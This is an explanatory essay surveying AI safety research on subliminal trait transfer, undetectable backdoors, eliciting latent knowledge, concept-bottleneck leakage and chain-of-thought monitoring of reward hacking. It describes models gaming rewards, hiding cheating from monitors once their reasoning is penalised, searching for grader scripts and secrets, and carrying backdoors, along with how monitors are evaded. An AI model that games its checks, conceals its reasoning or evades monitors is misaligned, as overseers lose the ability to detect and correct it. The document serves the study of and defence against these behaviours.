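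Hu and colleagues used a small model to select 25,000 of 740,000 pairs for sycophancy, and another 25,000 for misalignment. Training on either set increased the trait, even in four models unrelated to the one that selected the data, so the signal in selected data is less tied to one model than the signal in number lists. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed more generally that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

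### When transfer fails

Subliminal learning is often fragile. Hadley and Gultepe note that shuffling the numbers within each list destroys the signal, so the order of the numbers matters as well as their frequency. They report that paraphrasing also destroys it. But according to Gisler and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues had reworded the task given to the student, which weakened the transfer. The dolphin experiment shows that a paraphrase by the teacher itself can carry the trait.

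Transfer also needs a lot of data. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that most demonstrations use tens of thousands of examples. But *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) studied chains of models, each trained on the outputs of the one before, and found that once the first student had a trait, it faded only slowly along the chain.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on a particular training method. LoRA leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small addition to them, whose capacity depends on a setting called its rank. Transfer was strongest at middling ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on using the same system prompt in training and testing. The table shows how often students of a wolf-loving teacher named wolves, at rank 32:

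| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The Qwen and ChatGPT prompts contain only the model's name, its maker and a statement that it is helpful. A safety test could therefore miss the trait if it used a different system prompt from the one used in training.

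"Artifact" may be too strong a word, however. Hu and colleagues got more transfer than usual without LoRA by training only the table that converts tokens into internal vectors. By adding 16 random tokens to the system prompt, they also got transfer in Llama models that had shown almost none. Some of the most reliable results come from OpenAI's models, which researchers fine-tune through OpenAI's own service, and OpenAI has not published the training method it uses.

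### Finding a hidden trait

The original model can reveal what its outputs conceal from human readers. Hu and colleagues search for the system prompt s under which the original model would have been most likely to write the data. In symbols, they minimise the average of

−log P(y | x, s)

over all the requests x and answers y in the data. In theory, with enough data and no filtering, the teacher's own prompt gives the lowest value. Their method first finds a string of internal vectors that fits the data well, then asks the model to put these into words and keeps the sentences that fit best.

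The method recovered 20 prompts from number lists generated by teachers with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, and 18 of them named the right animal. When GPT-5.4-mini read examples from the data and proposed prompts, it never named the animal in 20 runs. The method also recovered traits from lists that had not changed the student trained on them, so the signal was present even in those lists.

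Gradients, the changes to a model that training on the data would favour, can also reveal a trait before training begins. Hadley and Gultepe found that gradients pointed partly towards the teacher's steering vector, more clearly in Gemma than in Llama, but they found nothing comparable for prompted teachers. Even with steered teachers, they doubt they could have identified the animal without a list of candidate vectors to compare with the gradients.

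An auditor can also compare the model before and after training. Minder and colleagues, whose work Hadley and Gultepe summarise, found that differences in internal activity can expose the new behaviour. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, identified the trait of nearly every student from its weights alone, including traits that did not show when they used the student to guide an image generator.

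Auditors often won't know what trait to look for. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, address this by training copies of a model on several different datasets generated by the same teacher model. They assume that each dataset teaches different skills but transmits the trait about equally. Suppose that in four datasets the trait has strengths of 0.9, 1.1, 1.1 and 0.9, and some skill has strengths of 2, 4, 6 and 8. The average change is five times larger for the skill than for the trait, but the skill's variance is 5, while the trait's is only 0.01. Dividing each average by the corresponding variance gives 1 for the skill and 100 for the trait, so the trait stands out.

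Egan and colleagues tested this on ten kinds of data, including number lists, code and news summaries. Removing the direction they found suppressed the animal preference with almost no loss of skill. Greatly strengthening it made the model mention the animal when answering unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France, so an auditor could discover the trait without guessing it first. But they tested only one model and used the same system prompt to create the trait in every dataset. A trait that appears only under certain conditions might not be consistent enough for the method to find.

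## Arguments that human-concept monitoring must be blind

People who read the owl teacher's number lists found nothing in them, although another method could recover the owl from the same lists. These readers were acting as human-concept monitors, which are people or programs that judge a system by descriptions people can understand, such as written reasoning, labelled concepts or the meaning of a text. There are several arguments that such monitors must miss some harmful actions, however good they become.

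### What follows from a fixed summary

Suppose a monitor receives only the description f(x) and applies some rule g to it. Then

if f(x) = f(x′), g(f(x)) = g(f(x′)).

The monitor must give the same verdict on every state in an equivalence class or, if it decides partly by chance, raise the alarm with the same probability for each. Even a cleverer monitor, with a better g, can't distinguish these states, because g receives the same input for all of them. The argument is valid, and it applies to a team of experts as much as to a simple program.

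However, this argument proves less than it may seem to. A monitor misses a harmful state only if it accepts the description that state shares with others. A customs officer who can't see inside sealed boxes could refuse them all, which would stop any contraband in them but also cost many honest traders their goods. The tank inspector can't similarly reject every mean of 20 degrees, because ten safe tanks also produce that mean.

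The argument also assumes that f stays the same. Suppose the inspector still gets the mean but may also read one thermometer a day, chosen at random. An operator overheats one tank to 38 degrees and keeps the other nine at 18, so the mean is still 20. Each reading has a one in ten chance of finding the hot tank, so the chance of missing it for 30 days is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. Over a month, one random reading a day is nearly as good at finding the hot tank as reading all ten, provided that the same tank stays hot and the operator can't learn which thermometer the inspector will read next. But the inspector still sees only what the thermometers show, so if they show whole degrees, the operator can still send messages in tenths of a degree.

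### Whether openings must exist

The equivalence-class argument doesn't establish that any particular class contains a harmful state. Gwern claims that properties such as permission vanish at lower levels, so openings must exist unless someone engineers them away. If true, this would fill the gap in the argument.

One of Gwern's examples, Matt Blaze's attack on master-keyed locks, fits the claim well. In an office building, each door should open for two keys, the tenant's and the caretaker's. Each pin accepts two heights, one from each key, but the lock doesn't check that all the cuts come from the same key, so it opens for any mixture of the two. If the two keys differ at all six pins of a lock, it accepts 2⁶ = 64 keys. A tenant can copy their own key, vary one cut at a time and note which altered keys still open the door. With ten possible depths for each cut, this reveals the master key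 in at most 54 trials, although there are a million possible keys.

But permission is also absent from the parts of secure systems, such as Dullien's array. Gwern's qualifier covers the array because Dullien engineered it. Cases that nobody engineered are harder to reconcile with the claim. No single molecule in a cup of coffee has a temperature, and the laws of motion for molecules allow a cold cup to heat itself by drawing warmth from the room. The coffee stays cold because nobody can set the movements of the cup's roughly 10²⁵ molecules.

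Gwern's reason therefore supports at most the claim that some states break the rule. An optimiser is much more likely to be able to reach such states in a computer or a lock, whose parts people can set one at a time, than in a cup of coffee.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Cryptography gives a more exact reason for pessimism. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model give the answer an attacker wants when the input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. With a backdoor in place, the company could sell applicants a small change to their forms, such as different final digits in the amount requested, that guarantees approval.

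One of their theorems applies to any training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Under that assumption, the company can plant a backdoor such that nobody without its secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. The bank could test the model on as many applications as it liked without finding the backdoor, although an expert who inspected the weights might notice unexplained extra machinery.

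Another theorem covers experts who can see everything, but only for networks with one hidden layer, whose weights are random and stay fixed while training adjusts the output layer. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored network from a clean one, even with all the weights, the training data and the random numbers used to produce the network. The company follows the agreed training procedure exactly and tampers only with the random numbers. However, anyone who sees one triggered input beside the original can work out the key and use it on other inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor would survive if gradient descent then trained the whole network, as it usually does in practice.

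The theorem about simple networks differs from the equivalence-class argument because the expert's description of the network leaves nothing out. The clean and backdoored networks have different weights, so they are not in the same equivalence class, but recognising the difference takes too much computing time, as with hidden messages whose key comes from a pseudorandom generator. A monitor that used non-human concepts would face the same obstacle, so the theorem gives no reason to blame human concepts.

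It also concerns an attacker who knows cryptography and controls the random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies a weaker and more common attacker, who can affect training only through the labels. For instance, the attacker might label inputs that contain a trigger so that the model learns to answer them with an insult. For the backdoor to work, the model has to learn from these examples a rule for which inputs count as triggers. A defender with the same number of correctly labelled examples can run the same training procedure and learn the rule equally well. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way is therefore also too hard for the attacker to install.

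Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded together when the attacker's secret was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when it was a random key of a kind used in cryptography. The result depends on the defender having examples of triggers, and a careful attacker may use the trigger so rarely that nobody collects any. It also concerns only learning the rule, not noticing that a backdoor exists.

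*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) considers an attacker who can choose the model's function directly. The attacker changes the function's answer on a randomly chosen trigger and almost nowhere else, and the defender must recognise the trigger when it appears as an input. Under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient defence works for all programs of moderate size. But defence is possible for decision trees of moderate size, and is strictly easier than learning the tree from examples.

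A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing hands, which removes germs nobody can see. Their example is a program P that adds and subtracts numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number r and asks P for x + r, then for y − r, and then for the sum of the two answers. All three answers are right about 0.85³ = 61 per cent of the time. If the user repeats this with new random numbers, the most common result will almost certainly be correct. An attacker who corrupted the answer for one particular x and y gains nothing, because the user almost never asks P about that pair.

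This works because addition has a known structure. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for machine-learning models when the true relation between inputs and labels is close to, for example, a linear function or a polynomial. These assumptions concern the world rather than the suspect model, but nobody has shown that they hold for tasks such as judging loan applications or code. Randomised smoothing assumes less about the task, but an attacker can defeat it by corrupting the model's answers for all the noisy copies of a target input.

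### Eliciting latent knowledge

A monitor might make up for what its description leaves out by questioning the system it monitors, which may have more information. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, asks how to train a model to answer such questions honestly. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose predicted video looks best. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera.

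To predict the video correctly, the system has to represent the theft in some way. The designers add a second part, the reporter, which reads the system's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on cases where people know the right answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts what the system represents into human terms. The human simulator answers with what a person would believe after watching the video.

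| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes the diamond | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty stand | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

The training data contain only cases like those in the top two rows, where the reporters agree, so nothing in the data favours the honest reporter. If people mislabel some cases, the data favour the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

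Designers could try to favour the translator by penalising complicated reporters, since the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning while the translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But if the system represents the world very differently from people, for example atom by atom, the dictionary may be more complicated than the simulator. Designers could also reward reporters that answer early in the system's calculation, before it has worked out what the video will show. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample in which a thief fakes the picture first and steals the diamond later. Once the picture is in place, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, so a dishonest reporter can answer "yes" before the theft is certain.

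These counterexamples show that particular training methods can fail, but they don't prove that every method must. Christiano and colleagues say it is unclear whether there is any fundamental difficulty. They look for a method that works in the worst case, so a method they reject could still work on most real systems.

There is evidence that models represent things they don't report. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, cite studies in which a model's internal activity predicted whether a statement was true, even when the model's text was misleading. They also tested a partial remedy. A model had to judge a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem, and training often rewarded it more for agreeing with a wrong answer than for correcting it. Each training prompt described how easily the evaluator could be swayed. The test prompts described an evaluator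 who could not be swayed at all, a description that never appeared in training.

With these descriptions, the model accepted 21.6 per cent of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9 per cent for a model trained without them. Three of the nine training runs showed no improvement. For about half of the evaluators used in training, correcting the user earned more reward than agreeing, so the model had some direct practice in being honest. The experimenters also knew every answer. The experiment supports the idea that a model can generalise to a stricter evaluator than any it met in training, but it provides little evidence about facts that no evaluator could check.

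### Leaks in concept bottlenecks

Designers can also try to make a system use human concepts. A concept bottleneck model first scores an input on concepts that people have labelled, such as "white wings" for a picture of a bird, and then predicts the answer from those scores alone. A person can read the scores to see why the model predicted "gull", but the scores can also carry information beyond the concepts they are named after, which researchers call leakage.

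Suppose the following four kinds of bird are equally common:

| Species | White wings? | Model's score for "white wings" |
|---|---|---|
| Gull | No | 0.1 |
| Tern | No | 0.2 |
| Gull | Yes | 0.8 |
| Tern | Yes | 0.9 |

A person who counts any score above 0.5 as a "yes" will find the concept perfectly accurate. In this example, whether a bird has white wings says nothing about its species. The exact score nevertheless identifies the species every time, so the second stage can predict it perfectly while appearing to use only wing colour. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage as

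I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the true concept, Ĉ the model's score for it, Y the answer and I the information that one gives about the other. Here the right side is zero and the left side is one bit. Nobody has to intend this, because training rewards correct answers and the decimals are free to use. It is a channel of the same kind as the one in CycleGAN's maps.

Leakage can also occur between concepts, when the score for wing colour contains information about, say, the shape of the beak. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured both kinds in four types of model, each trained once. Zero means that the scores carry no more information than the true concepts:

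| Type of model | Extra information about the answer | Extra information about other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck (CBM) | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding (CEM) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic (ProbCBM) | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based (ECBM) | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based model has almost no leakage, but only because it predicts the answer from the picture and not from the concepts. Low leakage therefore doesn't guarantee that people can see how a model decides. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that the stability of their leakage estimates depended on the kind of classifier they used to look for the extra information.

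Designers can close this leak. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), it does not occur in "hard" models, which learn the concepts separately from the task and round each score to yes or no before the second stage. These models are usually less accurate, because the list of concepts seldom contains everything the task needs. *In Defense of Information Leakage* notes that a model restricted to its concepts can perform substantially worse. People who want a transparent model then have to accept the loss or find the missing concepts.

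### A test for missing concepts

*Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to detect a missing concept. Its example is a traveller who believes the earth is flat and navigates by distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. On the surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other, but a traveller who goes down into the earth gets closer to both. To someone with no concept of depth, the two distances no longer relate to each other as they should.

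Parisini and colleagues call two known concepts and one unknown feature frustrated if the signs of their relations conflict. The unknown feature is frustrating if it moves both concepts in the same direction when they tend to move in opposite directions, or moves them in opposite directions when they tend to move together. To find candidates, the researchers use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. They then measure the relations, giving weight only to differences that affect the network's answer.

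They also calculate how much a missing concept can cost. In a simplified model with bell-curve distributions, the best possible accuracy using only the known concepts is

½ + (1/π) · arctan √(K/U)

K is the strength of the signal from the known concepts, and U is the strength of everything else, including noise. Suppose one known and one unknown concept both raise the chance of a "yes" by the same amount, and U is 1. If the two are unrelated, K is 1 and the best accuracy is 75 per cent. If they tend to rise together, with a covariance of 0.5, K is 1.5² and the best accuracy rises to 81 per cent, because the known concept partly stands in for the unknown one. If one tends to fall as the other rises, with a covariance of −0.5, K is 0.5² and the best accuracy drops to 65 per cent.

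In 600 artificial datasets, frustration lowered the accuracy of concept bottleneck models. The proposed measure detected this frustration, but a standard geometric comparison did not. Parisini and colleagues then tried two real tasks, recognising sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines and telling gulls from terns. For the headlines, the known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, and the missing concept was the intensity of the sentiment. In both tasks, measured frustration fell when they added the missing concept, with a p-value of 0.0488.

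That is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the ten training runs behind it used overlapping data, which weakens it further. The researchers chose concepts they already knew to be frustrating, so they have not yet shown that the measure can find a concept nobody has thought of. It would also miss any concept that creates no contradiction. In their flat-earth example, a treasure's depth affects whether it is within reach but has no relation to the two distances, so there is no frustration to detect.

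### When harm becomes visible

A monitor that lacks a concept can still detect the harm. The managers of the English eye department did not need a new concept to understand that patients had lost their vision. Christiano and colleagues argue more generally that people can recognise in familiar terms most of what they care about, such as whether they are alive, healthy and free. If a plan has made it unclear whether people are alive or healthy, something has already gone wrong. A monitor therefore doesn't have to understand every step of a plan, as long as it can tell whether people are safe.

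This reply depends on reliable instruments. Christiano and colleagues list ways people could look safe on camera when they are not, such as the camera pointing at a film or actors having replaced the people. They want a monitor that can tell these cases from the ordinary one, in which people look safe because they are. The monitor would only need to report that the picture has some cause people don't understand, without explaining it.

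Even with accurate instruments, the harm may become visible too late. The eye department's figures came out after patients had permanently lost their sight. A slow change may also damage people's ability to notice it. Christiano and colleagues imagine slightly altered air that gradually impairs people's judgement, so that by the time the effects are serious, they can no longer recognise them. The reply therefore works best for harm that appears quickly and can be undone, and worst for secret messages, which may do no damage until someone acts on them.

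Most of what a summary leaves out is also harmless because nobody steers it. If someone asks Bob for a number between 1 and 10 and he says "seven", the details of his brain chemistry decided the answer, and an onlooker can treat them as chance. Christiano and colleagues are content for a monitor to do the same, even if tiny machines in Bob's brain influenced the choice. Such details become dangerous when someone selects them for their effects. They give the example of a brilliant marketer who chooses a ten-second advertisement that leads the viewer, five years later, to devote their life to making paperclips without ever noticing anything wrong.

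Christiano and colleagues suggest detecting the result of the selection instead of the method. A viewer might become interested in paperclips after watching one of 1,000 advertisements that they had been equally willing to see. If the other 999 would have left them with no such interest, the outcome is suspicious, even if nobody understands how the advertisement worked. But this requires reliable predictions about advertisements the viewer never saw, and Christiano and colleagues are unsure that an AI system could supply them. The test would also wrongly flag ordinary air as manipulation, because most possible mixtures of gases would impair people's judgement.

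### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Many of these difficulties would be smaller if AI systems used the same concepts as people. The direct translator would need only a short dictionary, and a bottleneck of human concepts would lose less of what the model needs. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed that this will largely be so. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides the proposal into three claims:

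- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away from the system.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: many different kinds of mind or machine learn roughly the same summaries.

For example, someone who wants to know where a sled will be in a minute needs its speed and direction but not the position of each molecule. A machine making the same prediction would have good reason to use speed and direction too.

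*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that concepts depend on the observer. A system with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept "blue", and even systems with the same senses may form different concepts if they have different goals. In the essay's example, two programs play a game on the same grid of 36 squares, each black or white, and must use short rules because they have little memory. One scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half, so it needs the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". The other scores points for black squares in the middle and white squares around the edge, so it needs "middle" and "edge".

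In a comment on the essay, Wentworth accepts that narrow systems like these may use different concepts, but expects each to draw on the same limited set. A system capable enough to pursue many kinds of goal would need nearly all of them. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, for instance, but they developed concepts for both as their abilities grew. Wentworth agrees that the hypothesis would be false if capable, general-purpose systems with different goals failed to converge, but the grid programs are far too simple to test this.

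The disagreement may also depend on the kind of concept. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth attributes to Yudkowsky the view that AI systems will think in fundamentally alien terms, and gives that view a weight of about 10 to 20 per cent. Yudkowsky replied that he would not be surprised to find a concept of electrons in an AI system. He expects larger differences in concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings, such as "easy to understand", and thinks human values are largely of this kind. If he is right, AI systems and people could agree about the diamond and the camera but disagree about what counts as a good life.

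Even if an optimiser and its monitor agreed completely about concepts, the optimiser could still use what those concepts leave out. The tank operator and the inspector both understand temperature, and the operator can still send messages with it. A sender who shares the warden's idea of an ordinary letter can more easily hide a message in one. Shared concepts would make it easier for people to ask a system about such messages, but would not by themselves give the system a reason to answer honestly.

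The first claim of the hypothesis also weakens when someone is looking for the details a summary leaves out. Speed is enough to predict the sled's position because the effects of individual molecules usually cancel out before they reach anything far away. Even a natural summary shared by every intelligent system may stop being sufficient once something can pick up the details it omits.

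## What human-concept monitors catch in practice

In theory, a monitor can't detect a hack that matches honest work in everything the monitor reads. But most of the hacks researchers have studied in language models leave some trace in the model's instructions, written reasoning or actions, and monitors that read these often find it.

### Hacks written in plain language

Developers usually train a model by adjusting its weights, but nobody can read a strategy directly from billions of numbers. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) optimised the system prompt instead. They used GEPA, a method with two language models. One attempts a batch of tasks under the current prompt. A stronger one reads the attempts and their rewards, then writes a revised prompt. If the revision earns more reward on the same batch, GEPA tests it on separate tasks and adds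 it to a pool of candidates. Each new round starts from a prompt that holds the best score on at least one task.

Biddulph and Carroll chose three tasks whose rewards had known flaws:

| Task | Hack that earns reward |
|---|---|
| Answer multiple-choice questions, half of which contain a hint at a wrong answer | Give the hinted answer |
| Answer users who ask whether a delusional idea is true | Agree with users who trust AI uncritically |
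| Link two words through common phrases, then criticise the links | Leave out the criticism, so that an AI judge accepts the links |

For comparison, they trained copies of the first model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with reinforcement learning on the same tasks. Whenever a model hacked, an AI judge checked whether its prompt or, for the trained copies, its chain of thought clearly mentioned the hack. AI judges agreed with human annotators on 88 per cent of labels, and the annotators agreed with each other on 93 per cent.

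Among models that hacked often, the optimised prompts described the hack in detail and mentioned it more consistently than the chains of thought, which generally did so in passing. In the task with delusional users, the optimised prompts stated the rule for which people to agree with and which to contradict, but the trained copies rarely explained it.

A readable strategy is also easier to remove. Biddulph and Carroll told another model which hack to look for and had it delete the passages describing the hack. The flawed reward and the rate of hacking both fell, and performance on what the designers wanted improved.

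The result depends on the search method. GEPA's prompts are readable because a language model writes them in ordinary prose for another to follow. Searches that choose tokens by calculation can find prompts that work equally well but make no sense to people. Even GEPA found a few prompts that produced hacking indirectly, without stating it. An optimised prompt also doesn't need to mention something the model already does. In an early version of the word-linking task, the model hardly criticised its own answers under any prompt, so the optimised prompts did not need an instruction against doing so.

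In two of the three tasks, no prompt fully matched the reward that reinforcement learning achieved. But reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many attempts, so developers could use prompt optimisation to search for loopholes before training a model. The models writing the prompts seemed reluctant to suggest cheating, so developers would probably have to ask for loopholes explicitly, as Biddulph and Carroll did in most of their runs. Developers could also show the prompt writer a trained model's answers and rewards to get a description in words of what the training had taught.

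### Detection rates

The hacks in these tasks were simple. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, studied longer ones in Terminal-Wrench, a collection of recordings of AI agents working at the command line. The collection's creators instructed some agents to cheat, then asked language models to pick out the cheats from the full recordings, from recordings without the instruction, and from recordings that showed only the agents' commands and the computer's responses.

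Belenky and colleagues built a much cheaper detector. They trained a network of about 14 million parameters to turn each recording into a point, so that recordings of similar behaviour lay close together, and then fitted a simple classifier to the points. Training took 15 hours on a laptop. The table shows the share of hacks each detector caught when it also flagged 5 per cent of honest runs:

| What the detector read | Language-model judges | Small network |
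|---|---|---|
| Instruction to cheat, reasoning and actions | 82% | |
| Reasoning and actions | 62% | 83% |
| Actions only | 44% | 23% |

The judges and the network worked on different sets of recordings. Belenky and colleagues had removed about a third of the hacks from the network's set because the agents' text still referred to the instruction to cheat. On the network's test set, the judges caught 71 per cent of the hacks. A judge costs about a cent per recording, and Belenky and colleagues roughly estimate that their network costs ten thousand times less.

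The action-only figure of 23 per cent comes from a second network, trained without any reasoning text. It did best on runs where the agent looked for the scripts that would check its work or searched files for secrets. The hacks it missed consisted mostly of listing, reading and searching files, which honest agents also do. In a comparison on 167 hacks, the network that read reasoning caught 143 and the action-only network caught 74, including only seven that the other had missed. Adding the action-only network would also have produced 43 more false alarms.

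These figures may overstate how well detectors that read reasoning work. A language model had rewritten only the cheating agents' text, to hide the instruction to cheat, so the small network could partly have been recognising the rewriting. An agent told to cheat may also explain itself more openly than one that learned to cheat in training.

A detector's usefulness also depends on how common hacking is. Suppose a detector catches 83 per cent of hacks, flags 5 per cent of honest runs and checks 10,000 runs. If 30 per cent are hacks, as METR found for o3 on research-engineering tasks, it catches 2,490 hacks and raises 350 false alarms. If 0.7 per cent are hacks, as on METR's broader set of tasks, it catches 58 and raises about 500 false alarms. Reviewers would then find about one real hack in every ten flagged runs, compared with about one in 140 if they read runs at random.

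In the 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4o to look for reward hacking while they trained a more advanced reasoning model on coding tasks. GPT-4o did much better when it could read the model's chain of thought than when it had only the model's actions and outputs. The model often wrote explicitly in its reasoning how it planned to get round the task.

### Why models write their reasoning down

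A language model passes information through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. If a calculation needs more successive steps than the layers allow, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. For example, a model tracking a chess piece through 200 moves may manage a few moves at once, but then it has to write down the position and continue from there. A monitor can read those notes too. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) therefore describes the chain of thought as a monitoring surface, which exposes reasoning before the model acts.

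When a task is easy enough for a model to do without written reasoning, its chain of thought may or may not show what it is doing, depending on the model's habits. Biddulph and Carroll deliberately chose hacks that are this easy. For complicated exploits in code, which usually require written steps, they expect a chain of thought to be about as revealing as an optimised prompt.

As models improve, they can do more without notes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two abilities that could make written reasoning less informative: solving problems without it, and controlling what it contains. OpenAI found that the first ability improves as the model's perplexity falls during pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

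perplexity = exp(−average of log P(next token))

A model that always divides its probability equally among ten tokens has a perplexity of 10. One plausible reason for the connection is that texts often give a result without the steps behind it, so a model that predicts them well must have learned to do some of those steps internally.

Some architectural changes also make models better at reasoning without writing it out. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times before producing a token. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers say Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text.

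*Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (OpenAI, March 2026) found that the second ability, control over the chain of thought, was weak in the reasoning models tested. By November, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can strengthen it. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but concludes that chain-of-thought monitoring will get harder as models become more intelligent. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute also reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, and that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

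It may be possible to monitor models that reason without words. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared ordinary models with models that replace written steps with a small number of internal states. They tried to detect when a model had relied on a hint in a mathematics problem or a general question. For the models without written steps, they either looked for the hint in the internal activity or translated the internal states back into text. The success of monitoring depended more on the task, and on how much of the model's internal activity the monitor could see, than on whether the model wrote down its reasoning. But detecting reliance on a hint is a narrow test, because the researchers knew exactly what to look for.

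### When training reaches the monitor's text

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warned that this source of information was fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions might affect it. An accident at Google in 2026 illustrates the danger. In one small training run, which did not contribute to any released model, a penalty meant for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes what followed.

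Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61 per cent, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent at the end. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention hacking less.

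Suppose the 26 per cent rise applies to the number of hacks. For every 100 hacks at the start, there would be 126 at the end:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks the model mentions | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks it does not mention | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

Cheating had increased by a quarter, but someone who read all the reasoning carefully would think it had fallen by a tenth, and someone who only counted suspicious words would think it had fallen by more than half.

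This is the general pattern applied to the monitor itself. The written reasoning is a summary of the model's behaviour, and the accident made that summary part of the score. Training could then improve the score by changing the behaviour or by changing only the words. If the model doesn't need written reasoning to take a shortcut, it can drop the words and keep the reward it would lose by giving up the shortcut.

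*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (2026) analyses the incentives when an agent earns reward for completing its task and loses reward if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. As an invented example, let cheating earn 10 points and honest work earn 4, with a penalty of 20 for getting caught. If the monitor catches a share q of the cheats, cheating earns on average

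10 − 20q

which is more than honest work earns as long as q is below 0.3. Suppose the monitor catches 80 per cent of the cheats that the model describes and 10 per cent of the others. Open cheating then earns −6, honest work 4 and silent cheating 8. Training discourages the model from cheating openly, but it ends up cheating silently instead of working honestly.

A monitor that also read actions could change this. If it caught 44 per cent of silent cheats, the rate the judges achieved on Terminal-Wrench from actions alone, silent cheating would earn only 1.2, less than honest work. But nobody had trained the Terminal-Wrench agents against the judges. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations* argues that further training can make an agent better at avoiding detection, so a detection rate that deters cheating at first may later fall.

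Training can affect what a model writes in its reasoning even when the grader sees only the final answer. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes experiments in simple artificial settings where researchers penalised a model only for what it wrote in its final answer. When they penalised it for admitting there that it had cheated, it also stopped mentioning the cheating in its reasoning, even though the information was relevant to the task. The researchers suspect the same would happen in more realistic training.

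Anthropic has made a mistake like Google's more than once. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses an error that exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8 per cent of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic did not notice it for a long time.

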